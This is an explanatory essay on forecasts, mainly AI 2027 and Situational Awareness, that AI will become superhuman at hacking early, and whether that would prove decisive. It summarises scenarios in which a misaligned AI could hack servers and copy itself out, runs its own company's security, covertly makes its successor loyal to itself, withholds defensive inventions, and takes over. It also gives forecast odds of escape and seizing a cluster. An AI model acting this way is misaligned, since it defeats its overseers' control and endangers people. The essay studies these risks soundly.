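# Scenarios in which AI becomes superhuman at hacking early

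## The scenarios and the part hacking plays in them

Superhuman hacking means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems better than the best human experts can. Several forecasters have written scenarios in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach that level within a few years, with large consequences for states, for the companies that build the systems and for human control over them. The two main texts are a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner from June 2024 and a month-by-month story that five authors published online in April 2025. Both place human-level AI at roughly the same date, but hacking enters the two scenarios at different points and plays a different role in each.

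### The two texts

Hacking plays a larger part in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to do research at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' material to make it readable. The other authors are Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and when they reached an ending they threw the draft away and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal is predictive accuracy. The story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down,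 and they offer neither as a plan.

When the scenario was published, the year in its title, 2027, was the five authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Their medians (the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of having arrived) were later, and they have revised their dates since. Lifland's median for one milestone on the way, an AI that does all the coding of a company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, was 2030. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half its probability on later years, and they had to pick one path for the story. They consider everything up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends. They think the events of 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than they wrote them.

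*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is an argument, while the other scenarios are stories. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, he says for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside the 165-page essay, so both his money and his reputation depended on the forecast. He extends trend lines in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and on that basis calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He is also an advocate who wants AI companies to guard their secrets far better and thinks the United States has to stay ahead of China.

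### Some terms

A trained AI is stored as a file of learned numbers called model weights. In *AI 2027*, the file takes up several terabytes on a guarded server. It is an AI company's most valuable asset, and a hacker can steal it by copying it. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the AI without having paid to train it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure how much AI helps with AI research by an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier takes into account the time needed for experiments. It excludes progress from more computing power, which they estimate is about half of the total. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up only the other half, and AI as a whole improves about five times faster. A higher multiplier also brings diminishing returns sooner,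 without raising the limit on how far research can go. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Aschenbrenner estimates that by about 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. Because they would have to share limited computing power for their experiments, which he considers the most important bottleneck, he expects a speedup of only about tenfold, or a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the speedup rises from 1.5 times in early 2026 to 3 times in January 2027, 10 times in June and about 50 times in September. Both scenarios end in superintelligence, meaning AI much better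 than the best human at every cognitive task. In the racing version of *AI 2027*, this happens in December 2027.

### The plot of AI 2027, as far as hacking drives it

In the story, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, the first in a series of increasingly capable AI systems, in late 2025. The company wants an AI that speeds up AI research, so it trains Agent-1 to write code and browse the web on its own. As a by-product, this training makes Agent-1 a good hacker. OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests.

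Through 2026 the main worry is theft. China could speed up its research by nearly 50% if it had Agent-1's weights. OpenBrain begins the year at the second of five security levels on a scale from RAND, an American research organization, so it can fend off low-priority attacks from capable groups but not a serious criminal syndicate or a state. It reaches the third level by the middle of the year. China, short of advanced chips, starts merging its AI companies into a collective around DeepCent. Its intelligence services think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its defenses. In the end they wait for a better model.

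That model is Agent-2. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped from the company and "wanted" to survive, it might be able to. It could hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection and pursue whatever other goals it had from there. The tests measure only ability and give no evidence that Agent-2 wants to do this, and the scenario leaves open how well it would fare over the following weeks. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house and limits knowledge of its abilities to a small group, which includes Chinese spies.

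In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government, and the officials care most about its skill at cyberwarfare. Agent-2 is still a little worse at hacking than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and together they find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Their numbers and speed make Agent-2 strategically important before its skill is superhuman. AI moves from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities. Someone mentions nationalizing OpenBrain, but the President settles for stricter security terms in the company's defense contract.

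The new terms come too late, because China's leaders now order the theft, and it succeeds. This is the most consequential break-in in the story, and it needs no superhuman hacking. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it to China's spies and cyber units and mention no AI hacker on the Chinese side. AI plays a part only in the defense, where a copy of Agent-1 that monitors traffic raises the alarm.

The President retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent, the first in the story by a state with better AI hackers than its rival. By then 40% of China's AI computing power sits in a single zone that China has cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent gets Agent-2 running for its own research.

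From March onward, the speed of research drives events, and hacking becomes a background fear. In August, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". They also plan for a rogue AI escaping and seeking a foreign adversary's protection. China excludes chips at poorly secured sites from its national effort for fear of American cyberattacks.

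By September OpenBrain has put Agent-4, a superhuman hacker, in charge of the company's own security. Copies of Agent-4 watch the network for intruders, attack it to find holes, and patch what they find. This is the obvious choice given the constant threat of Chinese infiltration, but it is dangerous because Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers meant to give it. Even so, Agent-4 never attempts the kind of escape that alarmed the safety team in January. *AI 2027* treats an escape as possible but not the most likely course, since the company would probably notice eventually, whereas an AI that seems loyal gains responsibility and gets to design its successor. Instead, researchers collect circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October, and a joint committee of company and government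 has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### Hacking in the two endings

Most of the racing ending in *AI 2027* would still hold without the hacking. The committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 sets about making the next system, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4. It does most of this work openly, because the work looks like the alignment research that OpenBrain has asked for. It disguises the rest, and perhaps hacks the servers it runs on, which is about as close as hacking comes to causing the loss of human control. Later, *AI 2027* lists "untraceable cyberattacks on China" among the things Agent-5 could do with more freedom, alongside better power plants, profitable products and lobbying. Agent-5 then gains power by being useful and playing politics, and afterwards through the weapons and robot factories that the United States and China build at their AIs' urging. The two countries'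 AIs strike a secret bargain, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Hacking plays a larger but less dramatic role in the slowdown ending, where the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead. By December 2027 the United States and China have AIs of similar ability behind very strong defenses, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a "cyberwarfare deadlock". American attacks, together with the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow the Chinese project by about 25%. In February 2028, with the American AIs ahead again, the project is slowed by 40%.

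DeepCent's multiplier in the same month is 150 against OpenBrain's 200, so China remains close behind. America owes its advantage mainly to chips. The government has closed the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sold most of their computing power to OpenBrain, so OpenBrain has five times as much as DeepCent. The rivalry ends in a treaty that the AIs negotiate. In a footnote, *AI 2027* cites an older theory paper, which it interprets as predicting that the offense-defense balance (whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more) will eventually shift toward defenders. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement that puts numbers on AI hacking, tentatively expects that during 2028 both countries will be nearing a limit that favors defense.

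### Hacking in Situational Awareness

In Aschenbrenner's sequence, AI systems first take over AI research, the intelligence explosion follows, and the decisive hacking comes after that. In the more gradual of his timelines, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27 and by more than 3 times in 2027/28. In 2028/29 the speedup passes 10 times and brings superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner writes that by the time AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, it will already be well beyond human level in areas where training is easier, such as coding. One could infer that superhuman hacking should come early too, and Kokotajlo and colleagues make much the same connection between coding and hacking. But in Aschenbrenner's account of the intelligence explosion, hacking appears only once superintelligence exists. He expects such systems to find flaws in human code that no human would notice.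 He suggests that "perhaps some superhuman hacking scheme can deactivate adversary militaries", and that even early superintelligence might be enough for this. Hacking is one of several ways he describes in which superintelligence could bring military dominance, along with drone swarms and robot armies.

In *AI 2027*, AI hackers are a strategic concern for governments for most of a year before superintelligence arrives. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the decisive hacking happens when AI is also transforming weapons, science and industry, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome would be due to the hacking.

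### Early and decisive

Two claims about AI hacking are easy to confuse. The first is that AI will soon become better at hacking than the best humans, and will do so before it surpasses them at most other things. Scott Alexander holds something close to this view, naming cyberwarfare as one of the first AI skills that will matter geopolitically in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The second claim is that whoever has the better AI hackers gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals.

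Test results and the pace of AI progress can show whether superhuman hacking is close, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would let one state win a contest with another. That depends on how fast defenders repair their systems, how many important targets attackers can reach over a network, and what the victim can still do after a successful attack.

*AI 2027* expects superhuman hacking to come early but mostly doesn't treat it as decisive by itself. It does expect the leading country to build up "a decisive technological and military advantage" by default, as its summary puts it, but it attributes this to superintelligence in general and lists hacking next to strategy and weapons development. The cyberwar it describes slows the weaker side without stopping it. Aschenbrenner leans toward the opposite view, that superhuman hacking comes late and might be decisive. A reader can accept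 either claim without the other, because superhuman hackers could arrive very soon and still fail to defeat a well-prepared state, or they could be capable of winning a war but not exist until AI has changed a great deal else.

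## Whether superhuman hacking comes early

The forecasters' case that superhuman hacking will come before most other superhuman skills rests on general reasons why hacking should be easy for AI. Their dates for its arrival come instead from a numerical model that Romeo Dean built for *Security Forecast*.

### Why hacking might come before other skills

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives three reasons why AI will scare people with hacking before it scares them with bioterrorism. AI is improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies or bomb-making chemicals, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Only the first is about how skilled AI will be. The other two explain why the same level of skill would cause trouble sooner in hacking than in biology, and they would hold even if AI never outdid the best human hackers.

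Aschenbrenner expects AI to pass human level at coding before it does at skills that are harder to train. This is another reason to expect superhuman hacking early, as long as hacking is about as easy to train as coding. But in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the period of "uneven and peaky" abilities to last no more than a few years, which limits how far ahead of other abilities hacking could get. A Lawfare critique of the essay objects that plotting human and machine intelligence on one axis hides how different their strengths are. This objection casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's dates, but if anything it supports his point that AI's abilities will be uneven.

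In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt projected measured rates of improvement in language models forward to 2030 and expected the resulting model to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He argued that hacking should improve along with general coding ability, and that a model can search large bodies of code for weaknesses more carefully and on a far larger scale than people can. (By 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, AI was finding vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades.) Steinhardt also argued that evolution prepared people for seeing and moving but not for mathematics or code, so by the time a model matches people at understanding video, it will probably be well ahead of them at hacking. He was less sure about physical work, and gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model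 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari by itself in 2030.

Much of the model's advantage in his forecast comes from its speed and the number of copies that could be run. He estimated that the 2030 model would work at five times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times, and that its owner could raise this to 125 times by paying five times as much per computation. The company that trained it could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. But he guessed that each copy would do only several days' worth of human work before needing a reset or outside feedback. Such a model would be very good at searching for bugs, but it could not run a months-long break-in on its own.

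Hacking suits AI training in one respect, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. Steinhardt lists clear, automatic feedback among the things that would make a task easy for his 2030 model to take over. This advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* made this point about coding in an exchange that the software entrepreneur Steve Newman summarized in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. Coding tasks that take people months may offer few checkable results along the way, so Lifland doesn't expect AI to automate coding much before vaguer skills. The same should apply to a long intrusion into a live network, where an attacker may not learn for weeks whether anyone has noticed. The case for hacking coming first is therefore good for short, well-defined jobs, such as finding a bug and writing code to exploit it, but much weaker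 for whole campaigns.

### From Cybench scores to a hacking horizon

Dean starts from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. In these "capture the flag" competitions, teams break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. At least one human team solved each task, and the fastest team's time ranges from 2 minutes to 25 hours. Dean forecasts the score of the best model inside a company, which may be better than any released model. The model gets up to ten tries at each task, with feedback on whether each try was correct. Its computing power can cost no more than paying people to do the same task.

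He first fits a logistic curve to the scores, an S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, and flattens as it nears a ceiling. On this curve, OpenBrain's score rises from 40% in December 2024 to 80% a year later and 100% in December 2026.

A benchmark can't measure further improvement once an AI solves every task, so Dean converts the scores into a hacking horizon. An AI has a horizon of T if it solves half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team time T. Competition tasks are better specified than real ones, so he treats a success rate of about 100% on competition tasks of a given length as equivalent to 50% on hacking tasks in general. He then divides that length by five, because competition organizers pick problems that have a solution, whereas a team facing a real target might have to try about five approaches before one worked. The longest Cybench task took 25 hours,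 so an AI with a perfect score gets a horizon of 25 ÷ 5 = 5 hours.

This last reason may not support dividing. The horizon is measured in the human team's time, and a team that tries five approaches takes five times as long, so an AI that can follow each approach through might warrant a longer horizon. The division makes more sense as a general allowance for real hacking being harder than competitions.

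From 2027 onward Dean has no scores left to project. He assumes that hacking skill is closely correlated with the AI R&D progress multiplier, and he uses the forecast growth of the multiplier to extend the horizon. These are his figures for OpenBrain's best internal model:

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | AI R&D progress multiplier | Top hackers matched for one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
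| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | 1.05 | under 1 |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1.3 | 1 |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 2 | 3 |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 5 | 15 |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 25 | 250 |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Dean calculates the last column by multiplying the horizon by the five people in the team and dividing by an eight-hour working day. In August 2027, the 400-hour horizon gives 400 × 5 = 2,000 person-hours, which is 2,000 ÷ 8 = 250 top hackers working for a day, or ten working for a month of 200 hours. Bigger teams lose some efficiency but gain some from specialization, and Dean assumes that these effects roughly cancel out. He did not apply the formula everywhere, because DeepCent's 4,000-hour horizon in December 2027 should give 2,500 hackers for a day, but he lists 5,000.

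On these figures, when AI becomes superhuman at hacking depends on how long the job is. In December 2026, OpenBrain's AI can replace three top hackers for a day, but it cannot replace even one for a month until some time between April and August 2027.

### How much depends on an intelligence explosion

In the first two years of Dean's forecast, the horizon grows 30-fold, from 10 minutes to 5 hours, doubling about every five months. In the third year it grows 40,000-fold, doubling about every 24 days. By the end, the AI solves half of the tasks that would take five top hackers a century of full-time work. At the rate of the first two years, the horizon would instead be about 27 hours in December 2027 and would not reach 400 hours until the middle of 2029.

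The difference is due to the intelligence explosion. Over the same third year, the multiplier rises 500-fold, from 2 to 1,000. Dean gives no formula connecting it to the horizon, but OpenBrain's numbers happen to fit one. In each four-month step of 2027, the factor by which the horizon grows is roughly the factor by which the multiplier grows, raised to the power 1.7. DeepCent's numbers fit no such formula. The multiplier measures how fast research is going, while the horizon measures how good the AI has become. It is reasonable to expect them to rise together, since an AI that speeds up research a great deal is probably also an excellent programmer. But if some bottleneck held the multiplier at 5, Dean's method would leave the horizon stuck at 24 hours, even though OpenBrain would still be improving its algorithms five times faster than people could alone.

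The conversion into numbers of hackers has a separate flaw. Dean defines the horizon by success on 50% of tasks, but he counts an AI as replacing a team only if it can complete 95% of that team's tasks more cheaply or faster. His arithmetic uses the same person-hours for both standards, so it treats an AI that completes half of all 2,000-person-hour jobs as if it could complete 95% of them. The true figure for August 2027 should therefore be below 250, perhaps far below. The failures matter in hacking because a failed attempt can alert the defender.

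Both problems affect the part of the forecast in which AI far surpasses human hackers, which also depends on the multiplier. They don't affect the forecast that AI would solve all of Cybench by the end of 2026.

### The dispute over the timelines

In *AI 2027*, the multiplier rises sharply after March 2027, when OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that is better at coding than the company's best engineer. *Comments on AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the project started, and that the team decided not to change the story when his median moved to a later date.

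The most detailed criticism of that date is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. It addresses the model for superhuman coders but not Dean's hacking forecast. The model starts from the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate, a measure from the evaluation group METR. The forecasters began with 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

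titotal showed that this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes time T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then infinitely many doublings take

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀/α.

With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the total is 45 months, and it doesn't depend on the starting ability. When a Reddit user lowered the starting ability from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The forecasters also gave about 40% to an ordinary exponential curve, but they added a speedup from AI doing AI research, so that curve accelerates too.

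Apart from a recent uptick in the data, the forecasters' main reason for the faster curve was that long tasks may demand few extra skills. They thought going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubts this, because an amateur can get through a week's job with tutorials and copied code, but a year's job takes experience. AI also has fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. The same disagreement applies to hacking, where Dean's horizon has to grow from hours to years.

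titotal also objects that early data cannot show where a logistic curve will flatten, which is relevant to Dean's first step. The forecasters had fitted such a curve too, to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and had to guess its ceiling. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve was already almost flat. The forecasters' simulation used dates set by hand anyway. Dean avoids the most serious part of this problem because nobody can score above 100% on Cybench, so he only has to estimate how quickly AI reaches that score.

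titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the METR data, to show how little the data constrain forecasts. On five of the curves, superhuman coders arrive in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, and on the sixth they never arrive. METR's plain exponential reaches the two main forecasters' thresholds in 2031 and 2035. titotal also found that a graph the team had circulated as its prediction did not come from the model.

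Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, and dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve. They defended using judgment where data are missing and still considered the model the least bad one available. Lifland had revised the model before the critique appeared. The new medians for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, with a probability of roughly 25 to 40% by the end of 2027. He said that without any built-in acceleration, the probability would fall but stay above 10%. They first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

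Other readers took positions in between. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* grants that the superexponential curve is unjustified but argues that imperfect models are still useful, while *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. Titotal has the stronger argument about the curve, because a model whose answer barely depends on how capable AI is today mostly reflects its makers' expectations. Those expectations come from people who have thought hard about the question and may still be right, but they aren't the same kind of evidence as a measured trend. If superhuman coders arrive in 2029 or 2030, the steep rows of Dean's table move two or three years later, but the rows up to December 2026, which he derived from Cybench, don't change.

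In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman disputes the size of the speedups. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, holds that the part of a process you cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole. By his tally, the forecasters think human researchers without AI help or extra computing power would need well over a century to get from the AI of 2025 to superintelligence. They fit this into a few years by assuming multipliers of 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, and eventually 2,000. A comment in the discussion, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives an example in which AI is vastly better than people at most research activities but helps little with ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster.

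The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that the milestones already allow for this. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat people at every activity that would otherwise hold research up, which in his view means nearly everything except vision. In his follow-up post, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached a milestone, but noted that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach. He still found the largest speedups hard to accept, though he said his intuition could be wrong. Newman had also argued that big projects nearly always take longer than planned. Kokotajlo called that a reasonable criticism. Lifland gave it less weight because his own forecasts had erred in the other direction. Over three years, his median for AGI had moved from around 2060 to about 2031.

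The effect of a research bottleneck on hacking depends heavily on the speedup at which it sets in. A ceiling of 100 on the multiplier would rule out Dean's figure for December 2027 but not his figure for August, when the multiplier is only 25 and he has OpenBrain's AI doing what would be a day's work for 250 top hackers. To keep AI from overtaking human hackers in 2027, the bottleneck would have to limit research to a much smaller speedup. Newman thinks that is possible, because in his experience Amdahl's law often begins to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

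## Whether superior hacking would be decisive

Superhuman hacking would give a state a decisive strategic advantage only if it let the state do something its rivals could neither survive nor undo. The forecasters suggest that a state might use it to disable an enemy's armed forces, steal its best AI or cripple its AI research. They also worry that an AI might use the same skills against its own developers.

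### The case for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much as the American-led coalition's lead in weapons technology over Iraq in the Gulf War. He estimates that lead at 20 to 30 years in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and thinks billions of AI scientists would get through decades of military research in one to three years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

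Most of this advantage would come from new weapons, which someone would have to build. Hacking matters most in his scenario with the shortest lead. He writes that if the intelligence explosion is fast, AI could go from roughly human-level to far beyond it in a few months, so he thinks even early superintelligence might be enough to disable a rival's armed forces by hacking. He relies mainly on better sensors, tiny drones and missile defense to counter nuclear weapons, and mentions deactivating the weapons remotely only as an example of what wholly new science might allow.

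Aschenbrenner also thinks that whoever controls superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government, partly because it could hack any "undefended" military, election or television system. Limiting the claim to undefended systems weakens it considerably, since by then the most important systems would presumably have some AI defending them, even if a weaker one. He doesn't explain in either passage which military systems an attack would have to reach, or how long they would stay disabled.

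His argument about theft is more concrete. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter, he writes that he worries most about China stealing an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion, even from far behind, and the American lead would vanish. Both countries would race ahead with no time to make their systems safe. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a crash effort by the companies, China could probably still steal the weights if this were its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%. Such theft could decide a contest, but spies and human hackers may already be able to do it, so we learn little from this argument about what superhuman hacking would add.

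A surprise hacking attack could also be more tempting than an invasion, because it would be cheap and hard to trace, would leave the victim's factories standing, and might disable the victim's means of retaliating before anyone knew who was responsible. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a similar point about superintelligence in general, comparing it to the first nuclear weapons. He argues that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it right away, which gives a rival about to come second a strong incentive to do something drastic beforehand.

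Alexander also expects a political effect that doesn't require anyone to win a cyberwar. He predicts "intense pressure for government to step in" once AI masters cyberwarfare. Open-source AI would face restrictions unless its developers could guarantee that nobody could train it to hack. People who want to pause AI would lose ground, because nobody would want China's automated hackers to get ahead. He doesn't expect full nationalization, but he thinks governments would treat AI companies much as they treat uranium miners. One benefit he sees is that some rules might already be in place by the time AI could produce biological weapons. Government intervention is the most plausible of the large effects, since it only requires governments to be frightened of what AI hackers could do.

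### Dean's numbers for theft, sabotage and escape

Dean based several of his estimates on polls from two AI security events run by FAR.Labs in Berkeley. At the first, in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading American AI model before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. The majority is large, though even a random sample of 27 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and people who attend an AI security workshop are probably more worried about theft than most. The question also covered theft by spies, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI hacking. Seventeen of the 27 thought that no company would reach the highest of RAND's five security levels without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that a government spending over $100 billion could get a whole AI project to that level within six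 months.

Dean gives estimates for sabotage and loss of control by date. The first row of this table is OpenBrain's hacking horizon (the length of job its AI can do half the time) divided by DeepCent's.

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's horizon ÷ DeepCent's | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4 | 50 |
| Slowdown of DeepCent | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
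| Chance that OpenBrain's AI could copy itself out | under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Chance that it could take over a whole computing cluster | under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |

Dean's 40% slowdown measures how far sabotage holds down the rival's AI R&D progress multiplier. Even with sabotage, DeepCent's multiplier rises from 10 in August 2027 to 200 in December, so China still has an intelligence explosion of its own. Without sabotage, the multiplier would have reached about 333 by December, since 200 is 60% of 333. If it had grown at a steady exponential rate, it would have passed 200 about two and a half weeks earlier. At that multiplier, two and a half weeks amount to nearly ten years of algorithmic progress at the human pace, so the delay could matter a great deal if the race were close.

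The 30% is the chance that OpenBrain's AI would succeed if it tried to copy itself out. Dean lowered these figures to allow for very strong security. DeepCent's AI, for example, would have about a 50% chance on skill alone, which he cut to 10%. He didn't go lower because an AI that good would probably be writing much of the security code itself.

Dean used an online session in January 2025 to judge how skilled an AI would need to be for each feat. The session had ten participants and a 90% response rate, so each figure rests on nine or ten answers. The participants thought that if China's AI had a horizon of one day, America's would need a horizon of about 23 days to gain an extra month's lead within three months. They estimated that an AI would need a horizon of 271 days to take control of its own server in a data center that could withstand ordinary state operations, and 303 days to copy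 itself out. Dean treats both as roughly a year, or 3,000 working hours, which OpenBrain's AI reaches around October 2027.

He published a single number for each question, with no range, and doesn't say whether it is a mean or a median. If it is a mean, one person could have changed it a lot. For example, nine answers of 200 days and one of 1,200 average 300. The gap between 271 and 303 days is therefore not meaningful. The poll does suggest that this group thought sabotage would take a large lead in skill rather than a slight one, and that escape would take an AI that could do jobs lasting months. It can't support a particular date in 2027 or a probability as specific as 30%.

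Dean tentatively expects both countries to near a defense-favored limit during 2028, which also counts against a lasting advantage. As attacks improve, so do the friendly AIs that patch bugs and devise new defenses. He forecasts that American sabotage won't reach even 10% until August 2027, so hacking may be able to decide the contest for only a matter of months.

### Buterin's objection and the replies

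Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defenses roughly as they are today. He is mainly concerned with the biological attack in the racing ending, and describes defenses such as air filtering and early detection of new viruses. These only help if the AI can't hack every country's defenses and switch them off at once, so much of his case depends on computer security.

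He expects security to strongly favor defenders in the end. He grants that an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs. But if such tools were widely available, developers would run them on their own code and fix what they found before release. Some bugs would survive because people's intentions are hard to specify, and others because nobody would bother to perfect unimportant software. He argues that neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

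Buterin's evidence that bugs are becoming rarer is thin, since it is a trend line from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile. His argument from consistency is better. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write code free of such bugs, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts, and that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead.

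In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo's (2025) main reply is that the defenders might have no AI they could trust. In the racing ending, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The first superintelligences are misaligned, and they use their lead to keep rivals from appearing. He fears that even a friendly superintelligence would lose if it were six months behind. Abram Demski added that all the defensive technology in the scenario would come from AIs, the best of which are allied with one another. They could fail to invent a defense that threatened their plans, or deliver a poor version of it. He thought that hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems on similar data by similar methods.

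Tom Davidson, another participant, was less worried about the six months, because building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would take years. This argument is good if the attacker needs factories and robots. It is weaker for hacking alone, since an attack on software can spread much faster than anyone can build a factory. But if the attacker then needs years to turn access to computers into physical power, other people have time to disconnect machines and rebuild them.

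Davidson also doubted that an AI could hold back defensive inventions unnoticed. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for their own list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious, and the company could train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo answered that suspicious employees would never persuade enough of their colleagues, much as people who want OpenAI to limit its own power haven't succeeded. Lukas Finnveden replied that the comparison fails if nearly everyone at the company supports the effort. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be different, but said he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried staff below them. The dispute had come to depend on how a company's managers would behave, and neither side had much evidence about that.

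### What an attack would have to achieve

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists nine reasons to think attackers have the advantage and nine to think defenders do, then considers how AI would change each. It concludes that AI will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others, so there is no single answer.

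Lohn notes that cyberattacks have caused great financial damage and even deaths, but have achieved fewer strategic aims than other kinds of force. This is limited evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim, because the major powers have mostly wanted to avoid escalation while cyberweapons have existed, so nobody has seen an all-out attempt. Cyber operations also take a lot of preparation for each target, and their results are uncertain. AI could reduce both problems by preparing attacks faster and in greater numbers.

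More attempts help most when a single success is enough, as in stealing a file of model weights. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Disarming a nuclear power requires disabling nearly every weapon, because even a few surviving weapons could destroy cities. An attacker who had to disable 100 independent systems, with a 99% chance of success against each, would have only about a 37% chance of disabling them all.

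Real systems aren't independent, and one flaw in shared software could open many of them at once. Lohn warns that this risk could grow if a few AI systems write most of the world's code, but says developers could instruct those systems to vary their methods. Defenders can also take their most dangerous systems off the network, but Lohn notes that if attacks became easy enough, shutting down essential services out of fear could itself be catastrophic. Overall, superior hacking looks much more likely to succeed at theft than at disarming a prepared nuclear state.

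### Whether the claim feeds the race

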